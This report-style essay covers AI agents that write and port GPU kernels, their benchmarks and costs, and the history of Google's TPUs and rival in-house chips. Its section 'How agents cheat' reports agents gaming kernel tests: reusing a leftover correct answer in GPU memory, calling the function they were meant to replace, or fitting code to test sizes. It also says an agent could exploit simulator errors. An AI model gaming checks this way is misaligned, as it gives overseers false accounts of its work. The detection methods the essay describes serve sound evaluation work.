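2. It compiles the kernel and corrects the code if the compiler reports an error.
3. It runs the kernel on test inputs and compares the output with PyTorch's, allowing for small rounding differences.
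4. It times the kernel and may run a profiler, a tool that measures where the chip spends its time.
5. It revises the kernel and repeats the process, keeping the fastest correct version.

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to every number in the result and sets the negative numbers to zero. If each step has its own kernel, the result moves between the chip and its main memory five times, because the first kernel writes it and the other two each read it and write it back. The profiler would show the chip waiting for memory. The agent could then fuse the three steps into one kernel that writes the result only once.

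*KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents. One writes the code, while the other reads the profiler's output and recommends a single change for the next version. The jobs are separate because profiler output is long and contains few useful clues, and language models are worse at finding information in long inputs.

Feedback makes a large difference. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on writing kernels for 210 functions on an Nvidia A100. The model got 41% right with one attempt and no feedback, and 57% with five separate attempts. A fixed routine that returned error messages to the model reached 60%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 87% with the same model. The agent could decide what to run and test, though it also differed from the fixed routine in other ways. On functions where both the fixed routine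 and the separate attempts failed, the routine kept patching nearly the same code, while the separate attempts varied more.

### The choice of baseline

Much of this research builds on KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025 with 250 PyTorch tasks. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If a model writes correct kernels for 80 of 100 tasks and 30 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, its fast_0 is 80% and its fast_1 is 30%. The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

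By 2026 researchers could compare agents with human experts instead. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-BENCH*, chose 26 tasks for which experts had already written fast kernels, including forms of attention and parts of mixture-of-experts models. Each agent had up to 350 turns per task on an Nvidia B200. The scores below give average speed relative to the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote, with 0.5 for a failed task:

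| Author of the kernels | Without expert guidance | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | – |
| Plain PyTorch version | 0.056 | – |

The kernels that GPT-6 Astra wrote without guidance were on average 15% faster than the experts' and about 48 times as fast as the plain PyTorch versions. Both figures describe the same kernels, so a large speed-up may mainly reflect a slow baseline.

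The guidance explained the experts' ideas but left out their code. For example, one task updates a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers five times. The experts' method does most of the computation on smaller matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and updates the large one only twice. Such guidance made Claude Opus 4.8's kernels 67% faster and GPT-6 Astra's 24% faster. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, therefore depended less on human ideas.

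As in PyTorch's tests, the whole model sped up much less than individual kernels did. Sereda's team had KForge rewrite three kernels in Nvidia's serving software for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One ran up to 1.43 times as fast by itself, but the complete model produced 2.12% more text per second. The three kernels did not include the main matrix multiplications or the core of attention, which Nvidia distributes without source code.

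The results also varied with the kind of function. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 94% of the functions from cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, right, but its kernels ran at only 51% of the library's speed. It got only 68% of the functions from vLLM, the serving program, right, but those kernels roughly matched the originals' speed. Zang and colleagues ran two agents with two models each, and all four combinations failed on the same 13 of the 50 vLLM functions. These included a memory-saving form of attention and operations for mixture-of-experts models, both of which matter for serving large language models.

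### Less familiar chips

To find out whether agents also work away from Nvidia's hardware, Zang and colleagues took 110 PyTorch functions, 50 of them very common and 60 picked at random from the less common ones, and ran agents on six platforms. Besides Nvidia's A100, they used chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two platforms whose makers they agreed not to name. The agents wrote every kernel in Triton, the kernel language that works on several companies' chips. The table gives the share of correct kernels and their average speed, where 1 means that a kernel matches the platform's own PyTorch function:

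| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Unnamed platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Unnamed platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

AutoKernel, an agent designed for kernel work, did much worse on every other platform than on Nvidia's, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got between 83% and 96% right across platforms. The choice of model explained part of the difference, since Claude Code with GLM-5.0 fell from 72% on Nvidia to 37% on Iluvatar CoreX. However, results on Nvidia did not reliably predict which combinations of agent and model would transfer. Claude Code with MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly lower than with GLM-5.0 on Nvidia, at 69%,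 but got the same score on Iluvatar CoreX.

A correct kernel can still be too slow to be of much use. On Platform A, Claude Code wrote correct kernels for 89% of the functions, but they ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the platform's own. AutoKernel's kernels ran at 82% of that speed, so faster Triton kernels were possible for at least some functions. Speeds are hard to compare across platforms because they are measured against the chipmaker's own functions, and a score of 0.83 is much less impressive if those functions are slow.

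Unfinished platform software caused some of the failures. The compiler for Moore Threads' chips repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar CoreX, missing features or number formats affected at least 10 of the 110 functions, and the compiler sometimes crashed or stopped responding. An agent can work around a few such faults, but somebody still has to fix the compiler.

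Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other five platforms as on Nvidia's, and took 1.67 to 2 times as long. The agent needed about 9 hours for all 110 functions on Nvidia's chip, or 5 minutes each, and 18 hours on platform A. The extra time is modest even for a company in a hurry, especially since it can run several agents at once.

KForge did best on the chip with the weakest existing software, Intel's Arc B580, a GPU with few hand-tuned AI kernels. Its kernels for 37 tasks, each combining a matrix multiplication with several later steps, ran on average 5.13 times as fast as the better of PyTorch's two standard modes. Sereda and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fusing steps and to doing the multiplications with 16-bit numbers. An engineer could have made the same changes, but nobody had done so for those tasks on that chip. KForge also supports AMD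 and Apple chips, but the 2026 tests covered only Nvidia's and Intel's.

All these tests used languages that already worked on the target chip. MultiKernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, instead had models write in separate languages for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's AI chips. The models did poorly on platforms that were rare in their training data. Those models are now old, as is Opus 4.6, which produced Zang and colleagues' best results. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were almost twice as fast as those of Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6. Current agents would probably do better on unfamiliar chips, though Li and colleagues tested only Nvidia's.

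### How agents cheat

An agent that optimises a score may raise it without writing a better kernel. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Other researchers soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than PyTorch.

The agent had found a fault in the testing program. The program ran the PyTorch version first and left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. A kernel that did little or no work could then receive the same memory for its output, and the program would find the correct answer there. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

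An agent can also take simpler shortcuts, such as calling the PyTorch function it was supposed to replace or writing a kernel that works only for the matrix sizes in the test. Zang and colleagues scan the code for forbidden calls. They also run each program again with its kernel replaced by an empty one. If the output stays the same, the kernel did not produce it. A third check looks for signs of the kernel in the chip's activity records. Together, the checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per function and 30 when they had five. The third check works only on Nvidia's hardware, so cheating is somewhat easier on other chips. KernelBench-Verified, a benchmark from July 2026, adds hidden tests, which make it harder for a model to fit its code to inputs it has already seen.

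A company that uses agents for a real port faces the same problem. If agents wrote 1,000 kernels and 5% were faulty, a test suite that caught 90% of the faulty ones would miss five. One faulty kernel may be enough to ruin a model's answers, as AMD found when a DeepSeek model on its chips produced fluent but wrong text. Bing Xu's view that verification is the main bottleneck therefore seems plausible. Better agents can also write better tests, but somebody still has to decide whether those tests are good enough.

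### Anthropic's port to AMD

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its initial public offering that Claude Mythos Preview had got one model running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, work that it said had previously taken six to twelve months. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, reports that Claude wrote almost all the kernels autonomously.

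Taken literally, the claim means the work went 60 to 120 times as fast, but it covers only prompt processing, in which the model reads a user's text before answering. A commercial service must also generate the answer, which makes different demands on memory and on the links between chips.

Anthropic described the result only as "a useful level of performance" and did not compare it with Nvidia's chips. Ported software that ran at half the speed of a well-tuned version might fit that description and still need months of tuning. No independent group has checked the result. Anthropic was selling shares at the time and also sells Claude as a tool for programmers, so it had two reasons to present the port favourably.

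Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had told what was probably the same story at an AMD event in July. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), he said that a single engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. Performance on Anthropic's leading model kept rising while the engineer was away. AMD had offered to help, but Anthropic declined. AMD had just agreed to supply Anthropic with chips and invest up to $5 billion in it, so this event was not a neutral setting either.

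The port also started from a favourable position. The MI355X is a GPU with a working compiler, open-source kernels and PyTorch support. Anthropic already ran Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so its software was probably less tied to CUDA than most companies' code. A laboratory that had used only Nvidia's chips might need longer.

Even with these limits, the claim is important. Anthropic later ordered a very large number of AMD chips, which it is unlikely to have done if the software had run poorly. Anthropic may have relied on later work by its own engineers and AMD's, though. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes a multi-year collaboration in which the two companies will use Claude to tune Anthropic's workloads and speed up the development of ROCm. The companies evidently expect much work to remain after the first three days.

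### Other companies and a Reddit user

AMD also has a kernel-writing agent, GEAK. In 2025 AMD reported that up to 63% of GEAK's Triton kernels for AMD GPUs were correct, and that they ran up to 2.59 times as fast as the reference versions. The reference kernels were not necessarily the best AMD's engineers could write, so the speed-up has the same weakness as a comparison with plain PyTorch.

OpenAI uses agents alongside human engineers and Triton, a programming language whose creator, Philippe Tillet, works there. AMD says the two companies are using Triton to tune GPT models for Helios, AMD's new rack of 72 chips. Fierce Network reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had been running such models on Helios for three months. AMD's account does not separate the agents' contribution from that of Triton and the engineers, so it is weak evidence about agents alone.

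SemiAnalysis's staff also use agents to get new models running on AMD's chips on the day the models are released. Shan and colleagues write that this has become increasingly easy, although engineers at AMD and other companies still do the hardest optimisation.

The fastest port on record reportedly took 30 minutes. Zuhair, in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend*, describes a Reddit user who said that Claude Code had moved a whole CUDA program to ROCm in that time, with differences in data layout as the only difficulty. This report is also the least informative, because the user did not say what kind of program it was, and a simple program may need little more than the renaming that AMD's HIPify already does. Zuhair doubts that Claude Code would do as well on kernels that rely on a chip's particular arrangement of fast memory.

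### Why lock-in might weaken as AI improves

Downing argues that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia. The argument also applies to a takeoff, a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. Kernel engineers are scarce and take years to train, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent as soon as it has enough computing power. If a much better device appeared during a takeoff, agents could port software to it quickly. The device would then make the agents cheaper to run, which would speed up the next port.

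KernelGenBench used about 15 billion tokens in total and cost about $20,000, or $1.33 per million tokens. The specialised agents used an average of 5 million tokens per correct kernel, so each kernel cost less than $7. A thousand would cost about $7,000, while a single specialist might earn $1 million a year. This rough estimate excludes the cost of chips, human checking and the kernels that the agents could not write, and those kernels may cost more than all the others together.

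In terms of the switching rule, agents reduce F, the cost of porting, and d, the time it takes. Suppose again that a fully tuned new device gives three times the old chip's compute per dollar, and that the buyer looks three years ahead. The costs and times below are illustrative:

| Who does the port | Cost (F) | Time (d) | Fraction of full speed (e) | Yearly spending above which switching pays |
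|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $50 million | 1 year | 0.5 | $75 million |
| Agents write the kernels, engineers test them | $20 million | 6 months | 0.5 | $24 million |
| Agents do nearly everything | $2 million | 18 days | 0.5 | $2 million |
| Agents do nearly everything, but badly | $2 million | 18 days | 0.3 | None |

Cheap porting would therefore help smaller buyers most, because the largest ones could already justify the expense. But it helps nobody if the ported software is so slow that the new device does less work per dollar than the old chip. That makes the speed figure missing from Anthropic's claim more important than whether the port took three days or three weeks.

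A rough port can still be valuable. Suppose agents quickly produce software that gives 1.2 times the old chip's compute per dollar, and engineers raise this to 1.5 times after a year. Over three years, the buyer would save 83% of one year's spending on the old chip, before porting costs. Waiting for the tuned version would save 67%. Starting early would also put users on the new device a year sooner, which helps engineers find faults.

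The slowest remaining task limits how much time agents save overall. If a port takes eight months of kernel writing followed by four months of testing and gradual rollout, cutting the kernel writing to three days still leaves a wait of about four months. Agents would have to speed up testing and rollout too to reduce the total to days.

### Agents also improve CUDA code

Nvidia and its customers can use the same agents. The D2K-Bench results suggest that even expert kernels for Nvidia's chips could be improved, and KForge made Nvidia's own serving software slightly faster. If agents made software on every chip 20% faster, a rival would be no closer to matching Nvidia.

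But software that already uses most of a chip's speed has less left to gain. In SemiAnalysis's 2024 tests, Nvidia's H100 reached 73% of its peak and AMD's MI300X reached 47%. The table shows what would happen if agents brought both to 80%, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | Peak | Delivered in 2024 | Delivered at 80% of peak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 720 | 791 | 10% |
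| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 620 | 1,046 | 69% |

AMD's chip would go from 14% slower than Nvidia's to 32% faster. Agents that write equally well for both chips therefore tend to favour the one with better hardware and worse software. Even if agents were better at writing for Nvidia and got AMD's chip to only 60% of its peak, the two would be about equal. The gain would be smaller if memory or wiring limited the weaker chip.

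New methods would still tend to appear on Nvidia's chips first, but agents could shorten the delay before they ran well on other chips. If an agent could optimise FlashAttention for AMD's chips in a week, instead of the several quarters AMD took, researchers would have much less reason to stay on CUDA. Retuning software for every new generation of chip would also take less work.

A related objection is that agents know CUDA best. Sereda and colleagues point out that language models' training data contain far more CUDA than code for newer platforms, and AutoKernel's drop from 87% to 25% shows how much worse an agent can do on other platforms. Claude Code's steadier results suggest that this disadvantage can be reduced. A chipmaker can also give the agent manuals, examples and a working CUDA version to translate. KForge does this when it writes kernels for Apple's chips.

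AMD may even have an advantage. Its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read them to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia keeps important kernels closed. Shan and colleagues think this openness puts AMD in a good position as agents take over more programming, provided AMD can give the agents enough machines.

### Test hardware

An agent needs access to the chip to test a kernel or measure its speed. Shan and colleagues report that AMD is short of GPUs for its own programmers, and that agents have made the shortage worse. An engineer working on software that spans several servers used to need a couple of servers, but may now run dozens of agents that each need hardware for tests.

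An engineer running 24 agents, each on two eight-chip servers, would occupy 384 chips. AMD was adding about 2,000 chips for its developers in July 2026 and another 6,000 later in the year. Those 8,000 chips would support about 20 such engineers. Agents can share machines and write code while others run tests, so the real need is lower, but Shan and colleagues expect AMD to remain short of chips even after the additions. They estimate that Nvidia's developers have more than ten times as much stable capacity.

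AMD makes the chips, so whether it keeps more of them for testing is mainly a question of money and priorities. A large customer can also test on the machines it has bought, as Anthropic did. The maker of a photonic or analog device may have only a few prototypes, and testing on them may be slow. The Heidelberg photonic chip needs at least eight minutes to load all the weights of a small image network. Reloading them on each of the 350 turns that D2K-Bench allows an agent would take almost two days.

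Noise also makes the tests less reliable. A single multiplication on the Heidelberg chip had an average error of 19%. A test that allowed an error of 1% would reject nearly every correct program, but a limit of 20% would let many real mistakes through. Averaging four runs would still leave an error of 11%, so an agent would need many more runs to distinguish a small mistake in its code from the device's own error.

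### A device with no code to learn from

Agents could avoid the shortage of prototypes by working on a simulator. IBM and Extropic already offer simulators for their devices, and an agent can run as many copies as it has GPUs for. But simulated energy and speed figures can be badly wrong. Intel's Loihi 2 used nearly seven times as much energy with a full language model as the researchers had projected from one chip. An agent that optimised code on a faulty simulator might exploit the simulator's errors, much as Sakana's agent exploited the faulty testing program, and the code would then perform worse on the real device than in simulation.

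A device based on a new physical principle also has few programs for a model to learn from. An agent writing Triton for a Moore Threads or Hygon chip can reuse much of what it learned from GPU code. Nobody has written thousands of public kernels for a photonic processor, and a translated GPU kernel would be a poor guide because it assumes that arithmetic is exact and weights are easy to change. Agents would have to learn mostly from manuals and their own experiments. They may manage this, since much of the benefit of the loop of writing and testing kernels comes from feedback, but the published benchmarks don't test it.

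Developers of a new device must also give agents a compiler and a way to measure performance, or get agents to build them. Jeremy Nixon's claim of a 10-hour rebuild for D-Matrix suggests that agents can help with this work too, though D-Matrix makes digital chips.

How much agents can help therefore depends on the device. They could start by tuning the existing software for Lightmatter's photonic processor, but Microsoft's optical computer and Extropic's design first need new kinds of model. Agents that could do original AI research might help invent those models, but skill at writing kernels is little evidence that an agent can do such research.

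## Google's TPUs and other in-house chips

Google has run AI models on its own chips, called TPUs, since 2015. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that TPUs provide around three quarters of the company's AI computing capacity, while other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia's GPUs. Google could do this without persuading outside programmers to leave CUDA because it already owned the models, the framework and the data centres, but it took much longer to make TPUs convenient for everybody else.

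### Fifteen months to a working chip

Google's engineers discussed special hardware for their data centres as early as 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require its data centres to double, which would have been very expensive with CPUs (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Google therefore started a project to build a chip for running trained models, aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost, and bought ordinary GPUs for training.

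The team designed, tested, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, partly by keeping it simple. The chip sat on a card that plugged into Google's existing servers, and the server sent it instructions, so it needed no circuits to fetch its own. The chip supported only about a dozen instructions. To save time, the team left out many energy-saving features and any support for skipping multiplications by zero.

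The first TPU was a weak test of lock-in to CUDA, because it did work that would otherwise have run on CPUs. Google had also started the project before Nvidia released cuDNN.

### How a systolic array works

Reading a number from a large on-chip memory uses much more power than doing arithmetic with it. The TPU reads from this memory less often because it multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each unit holds one weight. On every clock cycle, it multiplies the input arriving from the left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

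Suppose a grid has weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 5 and 6 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 3 and 4:

| Cycle | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left unit: 3 × 1 = 3 | – |
| 2 | Right unit: 3 × 2 = 6 | Left unit: 4 × 5 + 3 = 23 |
| 3 | – | Right unit: 4 × 6 + 6 = 30 |

The chip multiplies the inputs by the matrix of weights to get 23 and 30, reading each input from memory only once. The next pair of inputs follows one cycle behind, so the units are not idle between pairs.

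The first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid of units that could do 65,536 multiplications per cycle while reading only 256 new inputs. This gave it a peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Programmers didn't have to manage the timing inside the grid to get correct answers.

A larger grid could have been slower for some models. One of Google's models used a matrix of 600 by 600 numbers, which takes nine steps and 18 microseconds on the 256-by-256 grid. A 512-by-512 grid would need only four steps, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. A company that knows which models its chip will run can choose a grid size that suits them.

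### The first TPU's measured gains

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card, using six of Google's own applications:

| Application | TPU speed relative to the K80 processor | TPU's delivered speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 1 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected network 2 | 60.0 | 9.7 |
| Recurrent network 1 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
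| Recurrent network 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 25.4 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional network 2 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The TPU was on average 15.3 times as fast as the K80, with each type of model weighted by how much Google used it. Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the researchers used performance per watt as a substitute for performance per dollar. A TPU server had 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of a K80 server.

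The TPU won despite delivering only 23% of its peak performance on average, which shows that a large enough hardware advantage can make up for poor utilization. Four of the six applications spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, because the team lacked time to design a connection to faster memory. The researchers estimated that using the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU two to three times as fast.

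The comparison favoured the TPU in some ways, and all but one of the paper's authors had worked on the chip. Google switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed, because running it all the time would have required more power and cooling. Boost made the K80 1.4 times as fast in a test on one recurrent network, and the same gain on every application would have cut the TPU's lead to about 11 times. Google also set a 7-millisecond limit on response time, under which the K80 reached only 37% of its possible output on one application, compared with 80% for the TPU. Nvidia's P40 had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's, but it was not available in early 2015.

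If compute per dollar doubles every two years, a 15-fold gain equals about eight years of progress, slightly less than the ten years that AI Impacts considers substantial. Nobody outside Google could rent a TPU until 2018, so at first only Google benefited.

### What a single owner could skip

Google's six applications accounted for 95% of its demand for running neural networks. The models were short programs in TensorFlow, Google's own framework, of 100 to 1,500 lines each and 5,600 in total. At the $11 a line that Thompson and Spanuth assumed, rewriting all six would have cost about $62,000. Google didn't need to rewrite them, because TensorFlow could run the same model on a GPU or a TPU. The expensive software was the driver and compiler underneath TensorFlow, which Google had to write only once for all six.

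Outside developers need manuals, stable instructions and old programs that keep running, but Google could do without much of this. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that TPUs, unlike CPUs, don't have to run programs compiled for earlier generations. Google's engineers have widened the instructions with each generation and recompiled the models. Because Google designs both the chips and the models, it can also have tuned models ready on the day a new TPU comes out, while outside developers can start tuning only after the release.

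The company could also move work from the chip to the compiler. The TPU team told The Next Platform, in *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team*, that planning hardware and software together had made its chips simpler to design and more predictable to program. On a TPU, the compiler decides what to keep in the chip's fast memory, whereas a CPU's cache does this automatically. Google's training TPUs also rely on the compiler to group operations that can run together, as Itanium did. This works better for neural networks than for ordinary programs, probably because the compiler usually knows the size of every matrix and the order of the steps in advance.

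### Training chips and JAX

The first TPU worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which were precise enough to run models but not to train them. TPU v2 added a 16-bit floating-point format called BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes at low precision. It also had links that joined 256 chips into one supercomputer. Google has since released four more generations for training:

| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chips in the largest supercomputer |
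|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 |

The peak speed of a single TPU rose 50-fold in eight years, while the basic layout stayed the same. Google can therefore reuse much of its tuning on new TPUs, which AMD cannot do with its MI455X.

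Google researchers introduced transformers after TPU v2 was designed, yet transformers made up 21% of Google's production work on TPUs within 15 months of publication and 74% in 2026. Recurrent networks fell below 0.5%. Critics had warned that chips designed for one year's neural networks would soon be obsolete. Jouppi and his co-authors credit the design's adaptability for the TPUs' continued usefulness. But Hooker's argument could also explain it, since researchers with fast matrix hardware had good reason to favour models that used it.

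The software used to program TPUs has changed more than the hardware. Google first programmed its training TPUs in TensorFlow and now mostly uses JAX, with a language called Pallas for hand-written kernels. It has used the XLA compiler throughout.

### What the software cost

The software took a long time to finish even though Google owned every layer. For the first 18 months after deployment, the original TPU's programs used all 24 megabytes of its main buffer. Engineers then improved how they allocated this memory, and the largest application needed only 14 megabytes. After two years of tuning, one convolutional network still ran at 15% of the chip's peak, but its developers were content because it ran more than 70 times as fast as on a CPU.

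*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) describes what Google learned from its first few generations of TPUs. One lesson was that it matters more for a new chip to work with the existing compiler than to run old compiled programs. Another, quoted in a set of notes titled *from Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, was that much of the progress on compilers comes after the chip exists, when programmers can time their code on it. The maker of a photonic or analog device should therefore expect its first working product to perform poorly for a while, even if it has prepared software on a simulator.

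The compiler also needs constant testing. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's standard tests for XLA include nearly 200,000 cases, and running them all on every supported chip takes well over a million executions. These tests still miss faults. A wrong position in a matrix, for example, may change a model's numbers without triggering an error message and ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. Tracing such a fault can take weeks, because many of Google's models compile into more than 10,000 steps.

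Cano's team found a way to catch more of these faults with little extra work. Google already tries many tile sizes each day to find the fastest kernels, so the team now also compares each trial's output with the standard version's. The team also uses AI agents to write further tests, reproduce failures and draft repairs, mostly on simulators. A human maintainer must approve each change. By November 2026 the programme had led Google to fix more than 142 faults, with another 103 findings under review. This was more than nine years after the first training TPU, and a start-up would have far fewer engineers to do the same work.

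### Opening TPUs to outside customers

Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. *Automatic Full Compilation of Julia Programs and ML Models to Cloud TPUs* (2018) explains that customers sent a program in XLA's format to a web service and could not control the chips directly. Synced's *PyTorch / XLA Library Reaches General Availability on Google Cloud* (2020) reports that TPUs at first supported only TensorFlow and Keras, a simpler interface for building models, which frustrated the many developers who used PyTorch.

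Google and Facebook released a general version of PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that connected PyTorch to TPUs, in September 2020. It took two years of work, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Cloud TPUs now better support PyTorch* (2020), and it sent any operation that the TPU couldn't handle back to the CPU. Mince and colleagues were using this software when they saw so many PyTorch functions fail on TPUs.

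Few outsiders used TPUs, partly because of poor software and partly because access was limited. Google kept most of the chips for itself until 2022, when its cloud division gained control of the group that sells them, according to *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, a December 2025 Reuters report in Business Standard. By the end of 2025, according to TechInformed, Google was also selling TPUs for customers' own data centres, and Anthropic planned to use up to a million. But Google's engineers had tuned the chips for JAX, while most customers had built their models in PyTorch, so those customers needed a lot of extra engineering to match the speed of Nvidia's chips.

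TorchTPU is Google's attempt to remove this mismatch. It uses a connection point inside PyTorch called PrivateUse1, so a matrix stored on a TPU is an ordinary PyTorch object (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*). A developer changes the device name to "tpu" and can run one operation at a time to find mistakes. PyTorch's compiler then turns the finished model into an optimised program.

Google released TorchTPU's code in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that training Qwen 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, reached up to 52% of the chips' theoretical speed. Throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. These are Google's own figures for one fairly small model, but Meta says it already runs language models, advertising and recommendations on TPUs through TorchTPU.

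TorchTPU could help most with keeping TPU software up to date as new models appear. In July 2026, the popular serving program SGLang still ran on TPUs through a separate JAX version, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026). With TorchTPU, the developers of such programs can reuse the main code for each new model. They still need special kernels for TPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) points out, so a researcher who has written a fast CUDA kernel must port it. Google's connection to VeRL, a widely used reinforcement learning program, was only a preview at the October release.

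This release came eight years after the first cloud rentals, while Google built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. Some of the difference arose because Google wanted most of the chips itself and had little reason to seek outside customers.

### New versions and Oracle's cloud

In April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running models. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Google worked on them for two years, guided by its DeepMind researchers' views on where AI was heading. Each chip is slower than its rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* lists TPU 8t at 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 35 quadrillion in training for Nvidia's Rubin. Google's advantage is that it can join up to 9,600 of its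 chips in one group. It also offers Rubin GPUs to its cloud customers, so it has not abandoned CUDA.

Google added two more TPU versions in November 2026. TPU 8tx has the same silicon as TPU 8t but uses AMD's CPUs and protects confidential data while the chip processes it. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package for AI agents that work with very long texts. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes Google as saying that a new chip takes years, but existing chips can be rearranged quickly to meet customers' needs. Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by then. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that Google had not announced prices or delivery dates for the new versions.

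Oracle plans to become the first large cloud company outside Google to offer TPUs. The service is due to start in 2027, and the companies expect capacity to grow over several years, according to their joint announcement in Investing News Network's *Oracle Brings Google TPUs to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure*. TorchTPU is already available, so chip supply and data centre construction probably explain more of the wait until 2027 than software does.

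### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the AI laboratories

Amazon has come closest to repeating Google's success. It announced Trainium, its training chip, in 2020 and offered it to cloud customers in 2022. Large-scale use began in 2025, when Anthropic started using a system with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips.

Amazon released its equivalent, TorchNeuron, a day before Google released TorchTPU. TorchNeuron is meant to let customers move PyTorch programs to Trainium without rewriting them. According to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*, Amazon also promised to contribute code that makes parts of PyTorch less dependent on Nvidia's chips. That code could also help makers of photonic or analog devices, who would have less of PyTorch to adapt themselves.

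Meta designed the first version of its MTIA chip in 2020. It cancelled an in-house chip in 2022 after a disappointing small trial and bought Nvidia GPUs instead. By 2024 it was using MTIA to help choose which posts and advertisements people see, a narrower task than running every customer's models. Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023. The next one, Maia 200, arrived in January 2026 after press reports of delays.

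| Chip | Start | Large use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | 2013, project begins | 2015 | About 2 years |
| Amazon's Trainium | 2020, announcement | 2025 | About 5 years |
| Meta's MTIA | 2020, first design | 2024, for recommendations | About 4 years |
| Microsoft's Maia | 2023, announcement | Still small at the end of 2025 | More than 2 years |

These times are measured from different starting points. Amazon and Microsoft must have started designing their chips before their announcements, so their true times are longer. The later projects were also harder than Google's was in 2013, because Nvidia had since built its GPUs and libraries around neural networks.

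OpenAI and Anthropic are too early in developing their own chips to add much evidence. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would develop accelerators with Broadcom and start installing them in the second half of 2026. Its chip is called Jalapeño. Anthropic's chip is only planned. Both companies own their models, as Google does, but they rent much of their computing capacity from companies that have their own chips to promote.
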